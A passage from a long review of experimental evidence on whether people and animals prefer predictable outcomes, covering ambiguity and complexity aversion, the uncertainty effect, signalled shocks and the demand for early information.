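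The students also disliked two-stage bets in general, including those with known odds. No theory based only on stages or only on layers fits both findings. Aydogan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 84 professionals at a conference of actuaries, who might be expected to handle compound probabilities better, and the layers mattered for them too. The layers also mattered in an online version with 740 students. Each of these students saw only one of the three kinds of two-stage bet, so the effect probably doesn't depend on pricing all three side by side, although everyone also priced a simple 50/50 bet.

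Chew and colleagues added a bet on an ordinary fact. More than 2,000 students in Singapore bet on whether the last decimal digit of a city's highest temperature on a past date was odd or even. Because that digit switches between odd and even with each tiny change in temperature, almost any belief about the weather makes the two outcomes equally likely. The bet has one stage and is easy to understand, but the answer already exists and somebody could look it up.

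About two-thirds of the students valued the temperature bet differently from a simple 50/50 card bet. About three-quarters valued an ambiguous deck differently from the card bet, and about the same share did so for a compound lottery. These figures include both people who preferred the uncertain bets and people who preferred the card bet. Attitudes to ambiguity and to compound lotteries had a correlation of 0.83. Attitudes to the temperature bet had a correlation of 0.58 with attitudes to ambiguity and 0.66 with attitudes to compound lotteries. A replication with more than 1,000 students in Beijing gave similar results.

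Chew and colleagues connect the temperature bet to John Maynard Keynes, who described the two urns forty years before Ellsberg. Keynes thought that both urns gave a probability of ½, but that the probability for one was based on more knowledge. A person could therefore prefer the known urn without being pessimistic about the mix in the other. This explanation also applies to the temperature digit, whereas a maxmin chooser would treat the digit as an even chance.

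### The complexity objection

People may simply avoid bets whose odds are hard to work out. The main evidence comes from compound lotteries, whose odds are known but take some effort to calculate. The two-ball bet is further evidence, because half of the 17-cent gap between the one-ball known bet and the two-ball unknown bet appears with the 50/50 urn, whose contents everybody knew.

Jabarian and Lazarus also had 158 people price a two-ball bet in which a computer chose the mix, with every number of red balls equally likely. This removes the ambiguity, since the chance of winning is a known two-thirds. People still valued the bet about as little as the one with the unknown urn. If ambiguity were the main problem, removing it should have made the bet more attractive, so this result is good evidence that the problem is complexity.

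High correlations are weaker evidence. In the same experiment, people who disliked the two-ball unknown bet also disliked a one-ball compound lottery and the two-ball 50/50 bet, with a correlation of 0.95 in each case. But each measure of dislike is the price of the simple known bet minus the price of another bet, so somebody who especially likes the simple bet will score high on all of them. If the bets' values varied independently and by the same amount across people, this overlap alone would produce a correlation of 0.5. The 0.95 correlations are well above that. Chew and colleagues also subtracted each price from that of a single benchmark, and their correlation of 0.58 between ambiguity and the temperature bet is only slightly above 0.5.

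Other results do not fit a general dislike of complexity. As Fox and colleagues point out, the bet with added chance in their fourth study was more complicated than a plain bet on the answer, but nearly half the students took it. Betting on the majority colour of a bag is no harder to understand than betting on one chip, yet ambiguity-averse people liked it less. The temperature bet is simple, and Chew and colleagues found that their results differed little between high and low scorers on a standard reasoning test. The premium for model ambiguity in Aydogan and colleagues' experiment is also hard to attribute to complexity, because the compound lottery it was measured against had as many stages.

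Complexity therefore probably accounts for much of the reluctance to take the two-ball bet, and for less of the preference between simpler bets. It also overlaps somewhat with ignorance. The odds of a compound lottery can be calculated, but a person who can't do the calculation lacks knowledge in much the same way as a person who can't see into an urn. Fox and colleagues cite research in which people distorted probabilities more when they were unfamiliar with the game of chance behind a lottery, even though they knew the odds. A dislike of complexity may be partly a dislike of feeling ignorant, but it is not a preference for predictable outcomes, because working out that a bet has even odds does not make its outcome any easier to predict.

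## Gambles that vary predictability when the odds are known or learnable

To test directly whether people prefer predictable outcomes, researchers offer them options that differ in predictability and either tell them the odds or let them learn the odds from experience. In such tests, people favoured the less predictable option when the prizes were snacks, but gave up some value to avoid lotteries with many outcomes when the prizes were money. In most of these experiments, something else changed along with predictability, so it is often unclear what people were responding to.

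### Lotteries over snacks and colours

In *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) tested active inference on 20 hungry students at the University of Salzburg. Each student rated 18 snacks, and the experimenters kept the six in the middle of the ranking to exclude any the student loved or hated. The students then made 300 choices between two sets of one to four snacks. They knew that one of their choices would count at the end, and that they would receive a snack drawn with equal probability from the set they had chosen. The outcome is certain for a set of one snack and has 2 bits of entropy for a set of four.

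The students preferred sets with higher average ratings, and they also preferred larger sets. In a regression that controlled for the average and variance of the ratings in each set, the coefficient for entropy was positive for 16 of the 20 students, significantly so for 14. It was significantly negative for three.

This behaviour counts as "surprise minimisation" because active inference defines an outcome as surprising if it is unlikely under the agent's preferred distribution. Suppose a student likes all six snacks equally, so the preferred distribution gives each a probability of one-sixth. A guaranteed snack is then log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits away from that distribution, a set of two is 1.58 bits away and a set of four is 0.58 bits away. An agent that minimises this distance takes the largest set, even though its outcome is the hardest to predict. The students were therefore seeking entropy,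 which is the opposite of preferring predictability.

As with the soup and salad choice, active inference predicts this only if the modeller treats the snack as a directly observed state. If residual noise also counts, the agent is indifferent between equally liked sets. Schwartenbeck and colleagues connect entropy with information gain, but in these lotteries there was nothing to learn about the odds.

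The experimenters then fitted an active-inference model and an expected-utility model to each student's choices. They selected trials where the first model gave an option at least a 70% chance of being chosen and the second gave it at most 55%. Two students had no such trials, and the others took that option 75% of the time. This gives the active-inference model only limited support, because both models had been fitted to the same choices. A model that describes the students reasonably well should be right at least 70% of the time on trials where it gives an option at least a 70% chance.

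Comparing the two models over all trials is more informative, though the evidence for active inference is not overwhelming. Active inference fitted 15 of the 20 students better, but one student accounts for about two-thirds of its total advantage. The experimenters' statistical method limits the influence of any one student. The advantage also nearly disappeared when the models assumed that all students followed their preferences equally consistently, rather than letting this vary.

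In a second experiment, 19 other students chose between sets of one to four colours. After each choice, a square in one of the chosen colours appeared on the screen for four seconds. No prize depended on the colour, so the choice resembled the one between two $10 machines, one that always prints a star and one that prints a random symbol. A person who liked to predict the next colour would choose the smallest set. The students favoured larger sets, even after the analysis accounted for their colour preferences.

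Boredom could explain the result with colours, since a student who always picked single colours would watch a dull screen. It explains the snack result less well, because the student would eat only one snack. A student who judged each set by its best snack would also favour larger sets, which are more likely to include a favourite, and the regression did not control for the best snack. People may also like seeing more items on the screen, a possibility that Schwartenbeck and colleagues mention. All items in a set were equally likely, so the number of items and the entropy always rose together. Testing a set of four snacks in which one came up 97% of the time, which would have only 0.24 bits of entropy, would help to tell these explanations apart.

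Schwartenbeck and colleagues acknowledge that they could not match the expected utilities exactly. In the half of the trials designed to be close, the average ratings could differ by up to a fifth of the gap between a student's most and least preferred snacks. The students' ratings also shifted during the experiment, and the regression used the final ratings, which making 300 choices may have influenced. However, errors in the ratings would explain the result only if they understated how much the student valued larger sets, and there is no obvious reason why they would.

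The sample is also small. Each student made 300 choices, so the individual results are fairly precise, but 20 students from one university (16 of them women) can't show how common entropy seeking is. Their published coefficients average 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 1.6. This is good evidence that students like these sought variety on average, but much weaker evidence of how strongly they did.

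### Four decks with the same average payoff

Goris, Brass and colleagues (2019), in *The Relation Between Preference for Predictability and Autistic Traits*, used money instead of snacks and offered people four decks of cards that differed in predictability. According to Sumiya and Katahira, who later reanalysed the data, each person made 200 choices. Every deck paid €250 on average, with normally distributed payoffs and a standard deviation of €0, €10, €30 or €70.

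The table shows how predictable each deck is to someone who has learned its odds. The entropy calculation rounds payoffs to whole euros. The last two columns give each deck's value to a surprise-sensitive agent with d = 0.5 and to a risk-averse person whose utility is the square root of money.

| Standard deviation | Expected absolute error | Outcome entropy | Surprise-sensitive value | Value with square-root utility |
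|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €0 | 0 bits | €250.0 | €250.0 |
| €10 | €8 | 5.4 bits | €245.6 | €249.9 |
| €30 | €24 | 7.0 bits | €236.9 | €249.1 |
| €70 | €56 | 8.2 bits | €219.5 | €244.6 |

People who disliked variance, forecast error or entropy would all rank the decks in the same order, so the order alone cannot show which of these they disliked. The size of the preference could be more informative, because ordinary risk aversion depends on the variance and has little effect at a standard deviation of €10, whereas the penalty for surprise is proportional to the standard deviation. If someone gave up €4 a card to avoid the €10 deck, it would be hard to explain that choice by the curvature of their utility.

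Early choices also involve ambiguity. A person who learns by drawing cards soon discovers that one deck always pays €250, but after ten cards from the widest deck, its average is still uncertain by about €22. An ambiguity-averse person might therefore favour the constant deck at first.

Goris and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people with more autistic traits preferred the predictable deck. They measured these traits by questionnaire in people without an autism diagnosis and found no correlation with deck choices. There would be no correlation if everybody liked the predictable deck equally or if nobody cared about predictability, so this result doesn't show whether people in general prefer predictability.

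### Fitting a dislike of surprise to people's choices

Sumiya and Katahira tested their surprise-sensitive model, in which a reward loses value if it differs from what the person expected, on the choices of 163 people from the deck experiment. They also used data from an earlier experiment by Yael Niv and colleagues, in which 16 people played five slot machines. One machine always paid 40 cents, one always paid 20 cents, two never paid, and a risky one paid 0 or 40 cents with equal chances. The main choice of interest was between the risky machine and the sure 20 cents.

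The surprise-sensitive model fitted both datasets better than three alternatives: a standard reinforcement-learning model; a model in which people value 40 cents at some multiple, a, of the value of 20 cents; and a model in which people learn at different speeds from good and bad surprises. For the 16 slot-machine players, the estimated penalty for surprise, d, was clearly above zero, although the method allowed negative values.

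This advantage probably does not come from a better account of how much people avoid risk. Once the agent has learned the odds, the risky machine is worth 20(1 − d) cents in the surprise-sensitive model and 10a cents in the model with curved utility. Someone with d = 0.25 and someone with a = 1.5 both value it at 15 cents, so they prefer the sure 20 cents equally strongly. Only people's reactions from one trial to the next can separate the models. In simulations, the surprise-sensitive agent was less likely than a standard learner to repeat a choice that had just paid, especially if the trial before had paid nothing. Sumiya and Katahira suggest that this slight difference may explain the better fit.

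The better fit is therefore evidence about how people react to unexpected wins. A dislike of surprise would produce the pattern, but so might a habit of switching after a win or a belief that luck is about to run out. None of the four models included either of these alternatives, or a direct penalty on variance or entropy. Spread and forecast error also rise together across the four decks, so a model that penalizes one will also fit people who dislike the other.

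A better fit also does not show that people avoided surprise, because the model can describe people who enjoy it, with a negative d that makes an unexpected reward more valuable. Sumiya and Katahira report a test of whether d was positive for the 16 slot-machine players, but for the 163 people who drew from the decks, they report in the main text only that the model fitted best.

### Autistic traits and autistic adults

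Insistence on sameness is a core symptom of autism, so autistic people are a natural group to test for a strong preference for predictability. Goris and colleagues gave their participants two tasks besides the decks. In one, people rated tone sequences that varied in predictability. In the other, they rated images that each followed a similar or dissimilar image shown too briefly to notice. People with more autistic traits more strongly preferred predictable tone sequences and images that followed a similar one.

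The result with tones is more relevant, because an image that people did not consciously see may make the next one easier to process without helping them to forecast it. People who prefer predictable tones may still not prefer complete predictability. *Sweet spot in music* describes liking as an inverted U, in which people most enjoy moderately predictable music. People with more autistic traits may therefore have a peak further towards the predictable end.

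In the deck task, the one sign of a link was that people with more autistic traits chose the predictable deck faster. Goris and colleagues found this in an unplanned analysis, and choosing a deck faster does not mean choosing it more often. In a conference abstract, Goris and colleagues suggested that the link may appear only when people state their preferences explicitly. Other studies also suggest that the link is limited. *Autistic traits in the general population do not correlate with a preference* (Goris, Deschrijver and colleagues, 2017) found that people in general liked "associative information", regardless of their autistic traits. *Non-clinical autistic traits correlate with social and ethical but not with financial* found that autistic traits were unrelated to financial risk-taking.

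Macchia, Albantakis and Brem, in *Autistic Adults Avoid Unpredictability in Decision-Making* (2024), compared 32 autistic adults with 31 non-autistic adults on two tasks. In the Iowa Gambling Task, people draw 100 cards from four decks without knowing the odds. Two of the decks, A and B, lose money on average. Both pay $100 a card, but A has frequent losses of varying size, while B has rare losses of $1,250. The table compares A and B under the standard schedule of losses, in which each loses $25 a card on average.

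| | Deck A | Deck B |
|---|---|---|
| Losses in every ten cards | Five, from $150 to $350 | One of $1,250 |
| Standard deviation | $135 | $375 |
| Expected absolute error | $125 | $225 |
| Outcome entropy | 2.16 bits | 0.47 bits |

Decks A and B have equal average payoffs, but deck B has much less entropy, much more variance and a larger expected forecast error. The measures rarely disagree like this when average payoffs are equal. As the task went on, autistic participants chose deck A less and deck B more, compared with the non-autistic group. In each successive block of 20 cards, non-autistic participants took about half a card fewer from deck B, while autistic participants took slightly more. A dislike of entropy would explain this difference, but a dislike of variance or forecast error would not.

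The difference could also come from a preference for frequent wins. Someone who has drawn 20 cards from deck B has probably seen only two losses, and may not take rare losses seriously enough. Macchia and colleagues point out that non-autistic people often favour deck B too, and that autistic participants in a 2015 study by Zhang and colleagues came to prefer deck A. They also cite a large meta-analysis that found no difference in overall task performance between autistic and non-autistic people.

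Their own groups did not differ in overall performance either. The autistic group did worse in later blocks only when the analysis excluded one autistic participant who had quickly worked out the best strategy. The groups also differed in age and sex, which the analysis adjusted for, and half of the autistic group took psychiatric medication.

In the other task, the Cambridge Risk Task, the odds are known. A token is hidden under one of six red or blue boxes, and people bet on the colour of that box. Betting on the rarer colour is riskier but pays more. Autistic participants took about a second longer to decide, but the two groups took similar risks. Macchia and colleagues conclude that autistic people avoid insecure outcomes when the odds are unknown but are not risk-averse in general.

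However, the second task could not have revealed a dislike of entropy. If five of the six boxes are red, a bet on red wins five times in six and a bet on blue wins once in six, so both bets have 0.65 bits of outcome entropy. Someone who cared only about entropy would be indifferent between the colours on every trial. The tasks also differ in more than whether people know the odds, since one requires learning from 100 cards and the other requires no learning. The contrast between them is therefore weak evidence that autistic people object to ambiguity rather than unpredictability.

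### Lotteries with many outcomes

Although the students in Salzburg liked more possible snacks, people seem to like fewer possible sums of money. Puri (2025) found in *Simplicity and Risk* that people demanded a larger discount to accept a more complex lottery, even if its moments (mean, variance and similar measures of shape) stayed the same. In 2022 Puri pre-registered online experiments in which people compared sure amounts with lotteries that had 2, 4, 8 or 16 outcomes. If the outcomes are equally likely, those lotteries have 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits of entropy.

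This is similar to the comparison between the $5-or-$15 gamble and the seven-prize gamble, which have the same mean and variance. A penalty on entropy predicts Puri's result, but the surprise-sensitive model does not obviously predict it, since for moderate values of d it slightly favours the seven-prize gamble.

Puri's own explanation is that people value simplicity. In the simplest form of the theory, the value of a lottery is

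V = E[u] − C(n)

where n is the number of outcomes and the cost C(n) rises with n. Other work on the subject defines complexity in the same way, including *Testing models of complexity aversion* (2025), which reanalysed an earlier lottery experiment. Fudenberg and Puri, in *Simplicity and Probability Weighting in Choice under Risk*, report that a cost of this kind helps to predict choices even when the model already allows people to distort probabilities.

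The number of outcomes and the entropy usually rise together, but not always. Adding a 1% chance of $10 to the $5-or-$15 gamble raises the number of outcomes from two to three but the entropy only from 1 bit to 1.07. Some of Puri's other findings favour simplicity over predictability as the explanation. The aversion varied with people's cognitive ability, which makes sense if the problem is working out what a lottery is worth, but there is no obvious reason why cognitive ability should affect how much a person minds not knowing the outcome. People also made more mistakes with complex lotteries, choosing options that were worse than the alternative on any reasonable view.

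How hard the options are to value might also explain why snacks and money gave opposite results. A person can see at a glance that a set contains four snacks they like, but has to do arithmetic to value a lottery with 16 sums of money.

Corgnet and Hernan Gonzalez, in *ON THE APPEAL OF COMPLEXITY*, tested whether lotteries with many outcomes can be attractive because people enjoy finding out what happened. People preferred lotteries with fewer outcomes when they got no immediate feedback on the outcome, but this preference disappeared when they got feedback. Someone who dislikes being surprised should mind a many-outcome lottery more if they are about to see the result, so the experiment is evidence against a dislike of surprise. It suggests that complexity makes lotteries less attractive, and that curiosity can offset this effect.

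Oprea (2024) compared lotteries with riskless versions of them. Each lottery had 100 boxes of money and paid the contents of one box picked at random. Its "mirror" had the same boxes but paid their average for certain. If 90 boxes held $25 and the rest were empty, the lottery paid $25 with a 90% chance, while the mirror always paid $22.50. People made similar errors in valuing mirrors and lotteries, and those who made larger errors with one tended to make larger errors with the other. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is difficulty with complex descriptions.

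If people misjudge a payment that is certain, the unpredictability of a lottery can't be the whole reason they misjudge the lottery. A mirror has no residual noise, though a person who hasn't done the sum may still be uncertain what it pays. Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu argued in a 2025 comment on the experiment that confusion about the task produced measurement error, which could make the two sets of valuations look more alike than people's real attitudes are.

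Complexity may also resemble ambiguity more than it resembles unpredictability. In experiments by de Clippel, Moscariello and colleagues, people undervalued bets whose chance of winning was hard to work out. Expected utility and people's beliefs about the odds could not explain this undervaluation, which the experimenters link to ambiguity aversion.

Varma's *The Simplicity Tax* describes some evidence from a real market. Goodman and Puri studied traders who bought binary options, which pay either a fixed sum or nothing, when they could have bought a strictly better product with more possible payoffs for about a third less. Either a preference for simplicity or a heavy enough penalty on entropy would explain this. Because these traders chose a dominated option, the penalty's strange implication that people will sometimes do so is less of an objection to it than it first appears, at least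 as a description of behaviour.

### Paying less than the worst prize is worth

The most extreme apparent dislike of uncertainty is the uncertainty effect, in which people value a lottery less than its worst possible outcome. Mislavsky and Simonsohn, in *When Risk is Weird*, describe the original experiment, which Uri Gneezy, John List and George Wu published in 2006. People would pay an average of $26.10 for a $50 bookshop gift certificate, but only $16.12 for a lottery that gave them an equal chance of a $50 or a $100 certificate.

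Expected utility theory can't explain this, however risk-averse people are. Nor can the surprise-sensitive model with d between 0 and 1, in which an even bet between two prizes is never worth less than the worse prize. An entropy penalty can explain it, but only if the penalty is very large. If the $100 certificate is worth twice as much as the $50 one, people gave up about $23 to avoid one bit of entropy.

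Mislavsky and Simonsohn offered a simpler explanation. To make a purchase risky, experimenters had added strange, unexplained features, such as a coin flip or an unlabelled envelope. Buyers may have disliked the strangeness rather than the risk. Mislavsky and Simonsohn therefore designed equally strange purchases with certain outcomes. In one, people paid to open a locked box and take out a gift card they could identify beforehand. In another, they bought a token they could exchange for a known card.

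Their first three studies used $50 gift cards for Target and Walmart. People would pay $39.37 for the card they valued less if they could buy it directly. They would pay $28.39 if they had to use a box or a token but knew which card they would get, and $25.60 if they did not know, so most of the drop came from the strange procedure.

The last step of $2.79 is close to a pure test of predictability, because the cards had the same face value and chance decided only which shop they were for. The difference was not statistically significant, and some of it may reflect losing the choice of shop. If people did value the cards less because of the 1 bit of entropy, the reduction was small.

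The table gives the average prices from later studies, which used cards worth either $50 or $100. The first two rows are from a study of hypothetical purchases, and the last is from a laboratory study in which one participant in 20 made the purchase with real money.

| Procedure | $50 card bought directly | $50 card through the procedure | $50 or $100 card through the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
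| Token | $43.50 | $31.64 | $37.23 |
| Locked box | $43.50 | $29.44 | $25.23 |
| Locked box, real money | $38.70 | $30.48 | $39.24 |

People paid less for a certain $50 card in a box than for the same card on its own, although both were perfectly predictable. With real money, they paid more for the unpredictable box than for the box with a certain $50 card, as they should. In the hypothetical study with boxes, they paid $4.21 less for the unpredictable box, but the difference was not statistically significant.

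These results explain why people might value a lottery below its worst prize, but people still paid less for the lotteries than a risk-neutral buyer would. A guaranteed $50 token and a guaranteed $100 token had an average value of $48.79, while people paid $37.23 for an even chance of either, 24% less. With the hypothetical box, the discount was 38%. With real money, Mislavsky and Simonsohn estimate that a risk-neutral buyer would have paid about $45.71, but the actual price was $39.24, 14% less. Ordinary risk aversion could account for these discounts, and so could a preference for predictability.

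Other results count against a general dislike of unpredictable outcomes. Several teams replicated the uncertainty effect, but Yang, Vosgerau and Loewenstein found it only when people said how much they would pay for a lottery, not how much they would accept to sell one. Someone who disliked unpredictability would also accept a low price for an unpredictable lottery. Mislavsky and Simonsohn cite research in which shoppers preferred a 10% chance of getting an item free to a guaranteed 10% discount.

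Mislavsky and Simonsohn see the dislike of unexplained features as a broader form of ambiguity aversion, since a buyer who sees no reason for the locked box may suspect that the seller knows something. They admit that their experiments lack a useful condition, a purchase that is risky but not strange. They could not find a good way to create one, because the riskless version of an ordinary risky purchase, such as buying shares, looks suspicious. People in their study rated a coin flip that paid the same on heads and tails as stranger than one that could pay different amounts. Making a gamble perfectly predictable may therefore make it less attractive for a reason unrelated to predictability.

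## Warnings, advance information and questionnaires

A warning can make an event easier to predict without changing the event. If two people each get five electric shocks and only one hears a tone before each shock, the shocks are the same, so ordinary risk aversion would not explain a preference for the tone. Experiments with snacks and lotteries rarely isolate predictability this way, because the options usually also differ in what people receive. But warnings can be useful, and wanting a useful warning is not evidence of a taste for predictability.

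### Shocks with and without a warning

In *The need to predict and control under conditions of threat* (1963), Lawrence Pervin asked 30 people which of several situations they preferred and how anxious each one made them. The situations differed in who applied an electric shock, the participant or the experimenter, and in whether the participant could predict it. In the unpredictable situations, participants had either no information or inconsistent information. People preferred the predictable shocks and found them less frightening, even when predicting a shock did not help them escape it. They also preferred to apply the shock themselves.

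John Lanzetta and James Driscoll found in 1966 that people will also act to get a warning about an outcome that is uncertain but unavoidable. In a follow-up, *Preference for information under varying conditions of outcome uncertainty, intensity, and delay* (1967), Driscoll, Lanzetta and Michael had people press one of two keys on each of 60 trials. One key gave a signal about which outcome was coming, and the other gave nothing. The signal came 0, 10 or 15 seconds before the outcome.

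People wanted the signal more when they were more uncertain about the outcome. A taste for prediction would explain this, since a signal removes 1 bit of uncertainty about a shock that is 50% likely, but only 0.08 bits about one that is 99% likely. However, people who wanted to brace themselves would also have little use for a signal about something they already expected. Driscoll and colleagues found only limited effects of intensity and delay, which counts against preparation as the main motive. People have more reason to prepare for an intense outcome than for a mild one, and a signal that arrives with the outcome leaves them no time to prepare. The limited effect of delay also counts slightly against a taste for prediction, because a signal that arrives with the outcome doesn't predict it. Some people may have pressed the information key because information sounded like a good thing to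 have.

### Preparation and safety

Psychologists have offered two main explanations of why a warning might be useful. On the preparation account, it lets the person or animal brace for the shock, which then hurts less. On the safety-signal account, a warning is useful because its absence means that no shock is coming. If a tone precedes every shock, the animal can relax between tones, whereas without warnings it can never tell when it is safe.

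Rats react less to a shock they have been warned about. Lykke (1962), in *Preception in the rat*, measured the skin's electrical response and found that a warning reduced it by up to 53%. Warnings given one second before the shock reduced it most. This fits the preparation account, although a smaller skin response does not prove that the shock hurt less.

Arabian and Desiderato (1975), in *Preference for signaled shock*, designed an experiment to separate the two accounts. They confined each of 24 rats to each side of a two-compartment box for 20 minutes a day. Every rat got five shocks, five five-second tones and ten minutes of light on each side, so the sides differed only in how these were timed relative to each other. In some compartments, shocks came only while the light was on, which made darkness a safety signal. In some of these, the tone also came just before each shock. In others,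 neither the light nor the tone was related to the shocks. They then opened the partition, turned off the tones and shocks, and timed how long each rat spent on each side.

We can calculate how predictable each side was by dividing the 20 minutes into 240 five-second slots, with at most one shock in each. A rat with no useful signals then faces 33 bits of uncertainty about when the five shocks will come. Safe darkness halves the possible times for each shock, which removes about 5 bits. A reliable tone removes the rest by the time each slot begins.

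| Group of eight rats | More predictable side | Less predictable side | Time on the more predictable side |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safe darkness and a warning tone (0 bits) | Neither (33 bits) | 72% |
| B | Safe darkness only (28 bits) | Neither (33 bits) | 82% |
| C | Safe darkness and a warning tone (0 bits) | Safe darkness only (28 bits) | 18% |

Group C matters most because the first two groups could have been choosing the safe periods. In Group C, darkness was safe on both sides, so the only difference was whether the tone warned of the shocks. All eight rats preferred the side without the warning. Rats that wanted predictable shocks, or wanted to prepare for them, should have preferred the side with the warning.

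Arabian and Desiderato concluded that their results supported the safety-signal account. But that account, too, has some trouble explaining Group C's behavior, because a reliable tone creates extra moments of safety. On the side with the reliable tone, silence meant that no shock was coming in the next five seconds, even with the light on. Arabian and Desiderato suggested that the tone had become frightening, and that this outweighed any comfort from the silence. They also suggested that the rats may have tried to brace when they heard the tone, and that the shock then punished the attempt. The tone's length may also have mattered, since Lykke's rats benefited most from a much shorter warning.

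In a 1972 experiment by Pietro Badia and Stuart Culbertson, rats could press a bar to turn on a light for three minutes. While the light was on, a tone preceded every shock. When the experimenters later changed what the bar did, rats kept pressing longest if it turned on the light without the tones, and they soon stopped if it produced only the tone. The light without a tone had previously meant that no shock was coming, so the rats seem to have been pressing for that sign of safety rather than for warning of a shock.

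A third possibility is that animals want to reduce uncertainty for its own sake. Seligman and Binik, in *Safety Signal Hypothesis*, point out that this makes nearly the same predictions as the safety-signal account, so experimenters can't distinguish the two with a simple choice between signalled and unsignalled shocks. To rule out both practical motives, an experimenter would have to match the safe periods on the two sides and give the warning too late for any preparation. Group C had matched long safe periods but also had time to prepare. Driscoll and colleagues used signals with no lead time, which prevented preparation, but they did not match the safe periods.

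### Stress and the chance of a shock

If people dislike unpredictability itself, an uncertain shock might be more stressful than a certain one. Archy de Berker and colleagues tested this in 2016 with a computer game. People guessed whether a snake was under a rock, and got a painful shock if one was. PsyPost reports that the experimenters used a model of how people learn to estimate each person's uncertainty from their guesses. Reported stress, sweating and pupil size all rose with this uncertainty, which is greatest at even odds. De Berker said that not knowing was much worse than knowing that a shock would definitely come.

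People reported more stress when they had a 50% chance of a shock than when a shock was certain, even though a certain shock brings twice as much expected pain. But they only reported their stress and didn't choose between shocks. If they chose whichever option was less stressful, they would pick the certain shock, which few people would do. They also had to learn the odds as they played, so some of the stress could have come from not knowing them.

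Uncertainty is stressful only in some settings. In *Anxious Responses to Predictable and Unpredictable Aversive Events*, Grillon, Baas and colleagues measured how strongly people startled while they waited for something unpleasant. People waiting for shocks startled more when the shocks were unpredictable, but people waiting for a milder blast of air to the throat did not. If people disliked unpredictability in general, it should have made both groups startle more, though perhaps not equally.

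The effect on stress is also disputed for shocks. Arthur (1986), in *Stress of Predictable and Unpredictable Shock*, criticised a review that had claimed unpredictable shocks were more stressful in short studies. The dispute is partly because different measures of stress can conflict. In Arabian and Desiderato's experiment, the rats in Group B left the fewest droppings, a common sign of low fear, but lost about 22 grams. Group C left more droppings and gained 29 grams. Arabian and Desiderato suggested that droppings reflected the short bursts of fear caused by warning tones, while weight reflected the background level of fear.

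### Giving up rewards to know sooner

In experiments with shocks, it is hard to rule out preparation and safety as reasons for preferring a warning, but neither has much to do with hearing early whether one has won a prize. Economists call information non-instrumental if it cannot help a person make a better decision. Someone who maximises expected utility has no use for it and would pay nothing to learn a lottery result today instead of next week.

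Kfir Eliaz and Andrew Schotter in 2010, and Armin Falk and Florian Zimmermann in 2016, found that people often prefer to get information early. In another 2016 experiment, by Daniel Bennett and colleagues, people gave up money to see a lottery's result before it was due, although seeing it changed nothing. In some situations, though, people clearly prefer to wait.

Animals can give up much more for advance information. Stagner, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *Human Choice Predicted by Obtained Reinforcers, Not by Reinforcement Predictors*, review experiments that began with pigeons choosing between two keys. Both keys led to food half the time, but after the pigeons chose one of them, a coloured light showed whether food was coming. The pigeons preferred that key. In a later version, the key with the informative lights led to food only 20% of the time, while the other still led to food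 50% of the time. The pigeons chose the informative key almost every time, giving up 60% of the food they could have had. When the lights on both keys were uninformative, they switched to the key that led to food more often.

The last comparison matters because the 20% key also has slightly lower outcome entropy, 0.72 bits compared with 1 bit for the other key. If the pigeons had chosen it for that reason, they would have kept choosing it when the lights stopped being informative.

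Pigeons also don't seem to value a signal by how much uncertainty it removes. Their preference for the informative key became stronger when the chance of food on both keys fell from 50% to 12.5%, although a signal about food then removes 0.54 bits of uncertainty instead of 1. They may simply enjoy the light that means food, especially when food is rare. Driscoll and colleagues found that people, by contrast, wanted signals more when they were more uncertain.

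The results of an experiment on children with developmental delays are even harder to explain by a wish for certainty. One box always led to a reward after 30 seconds. The other sometimes led to one, and the colour of a block showed the child in advance whether it would. The children chose the box with fewer rewards as long as the blocks were informative. A child who only wanted to know what was coming could have picked the first box. The children seem to have liked finding out, which they could do only if they didn't already know the outcome. When the wait was only 10 seconds, they chose the box that always led to a reward, so the preference depended on the length of the wait.

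Adults without developmental delays are much less willing to give up rewards for signals. In a video game with a similar choice, people who said they gambled picked the less rewarding, informative option 56.5% of the time, against 23% for people who said they didn't. Stagner and colleagues gave 67 students almost the same task the pigeons had done, with a 20% or 50% chance of a gold coin. Informative signals did not attract the students, even when the signals appeared 20 seconds before the coin, and the students' choices mostly depended on how many coins each option had given them. However, the coins were only pictures on a screen, and people with nothing at stake may not mind waiting to find out what they have won.

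### Knowing sooner and wanting less variation

Wanting to know sooner and wanting a less variable outcome are easy to confuse, because both can come from disliking uncertainty. A calculation with the known bet, an even chance of $0 or $20, shows how they differ. Suppose the player will learn the result either today or in a week.

One agent subtracts 10 cents per bit from a bet's value for each day it spends uncertain. It values the bet at $10 if it hears the result today and at $9.30 if it has to wait. It would pay up to 70 cents for early news, but if early news is free, it is indifferent between the bet and a sure $10. Another agent has the entropy penalty described earlier and subtracts $1 per bit when it chooses. It values the bet at $9 whenever the result comes, so it would give up as much as $1 for a certain outcome but would pay nothing for early news. The experiments on early information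 can therefore reveal the first agent's preference but not the second's.

Some people want to know a result eventually but don't care when, and others would rather never find out. *The value of useless information* (Alaoui, 2008) presents a theory of lotteries whose results a person may never see. If the person will see the result, the lottery is worth its expected utility, as usual. If not, it is worth a sure amount H, which may be different. Someone might value the known bet, which has an outcome entropy of 1 bit whatever H is, at $10 if they will see the result. If H is $8, this person is "doubt-averse" and would pay $2 to find out. If H is $12, they are "doubt-prone" and would pay to stay ignorant.

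Alaoui illustrates this with Huntington's disease, an inherited and incurable brain disease that usually appears in middle age. Studies have found that some people who are willing to be tested themselves do not want to know whether their unborn child has the gene. These parents may die without learning the child's status, so they seem to prefer staying in doubt, not merely waiting to find out. But they may also decline the prenatal test because it carries a small risk of miscarriage and the result may force a decision about the pregnancy.

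Gerten's dissertation, *Understanding Unpredictability*, examines something closer to a preference for less variable outcomes. In seven experiments, people gave up a substantial part of their possible returns to deal with a predictable partner instead of an unpredictable one. The experiments involved no warnings, so people weren't giving up returns to learn the outcome sooner. But an unpredictable partner usually makes payoffs more variable and often leaves the odds unknown, so people could have been avoiding either one. Other evidence in the dissertation suggests that surprise itself is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, contrary to the surprise-sensitive model, in which every surprise reduces a reward's value.

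### Questions that are pleasant to think about

The theory that people dislike thinking about unanswered questions also links the desire for information to attitudes towards bets. Golman and colleagues define an information gap as a question that a person is aware of but can't answer with certainty. How much attention the person pays to it depends on its salience (how strongly the situation brings it to mind) and its importance (how much the answer would affect them).

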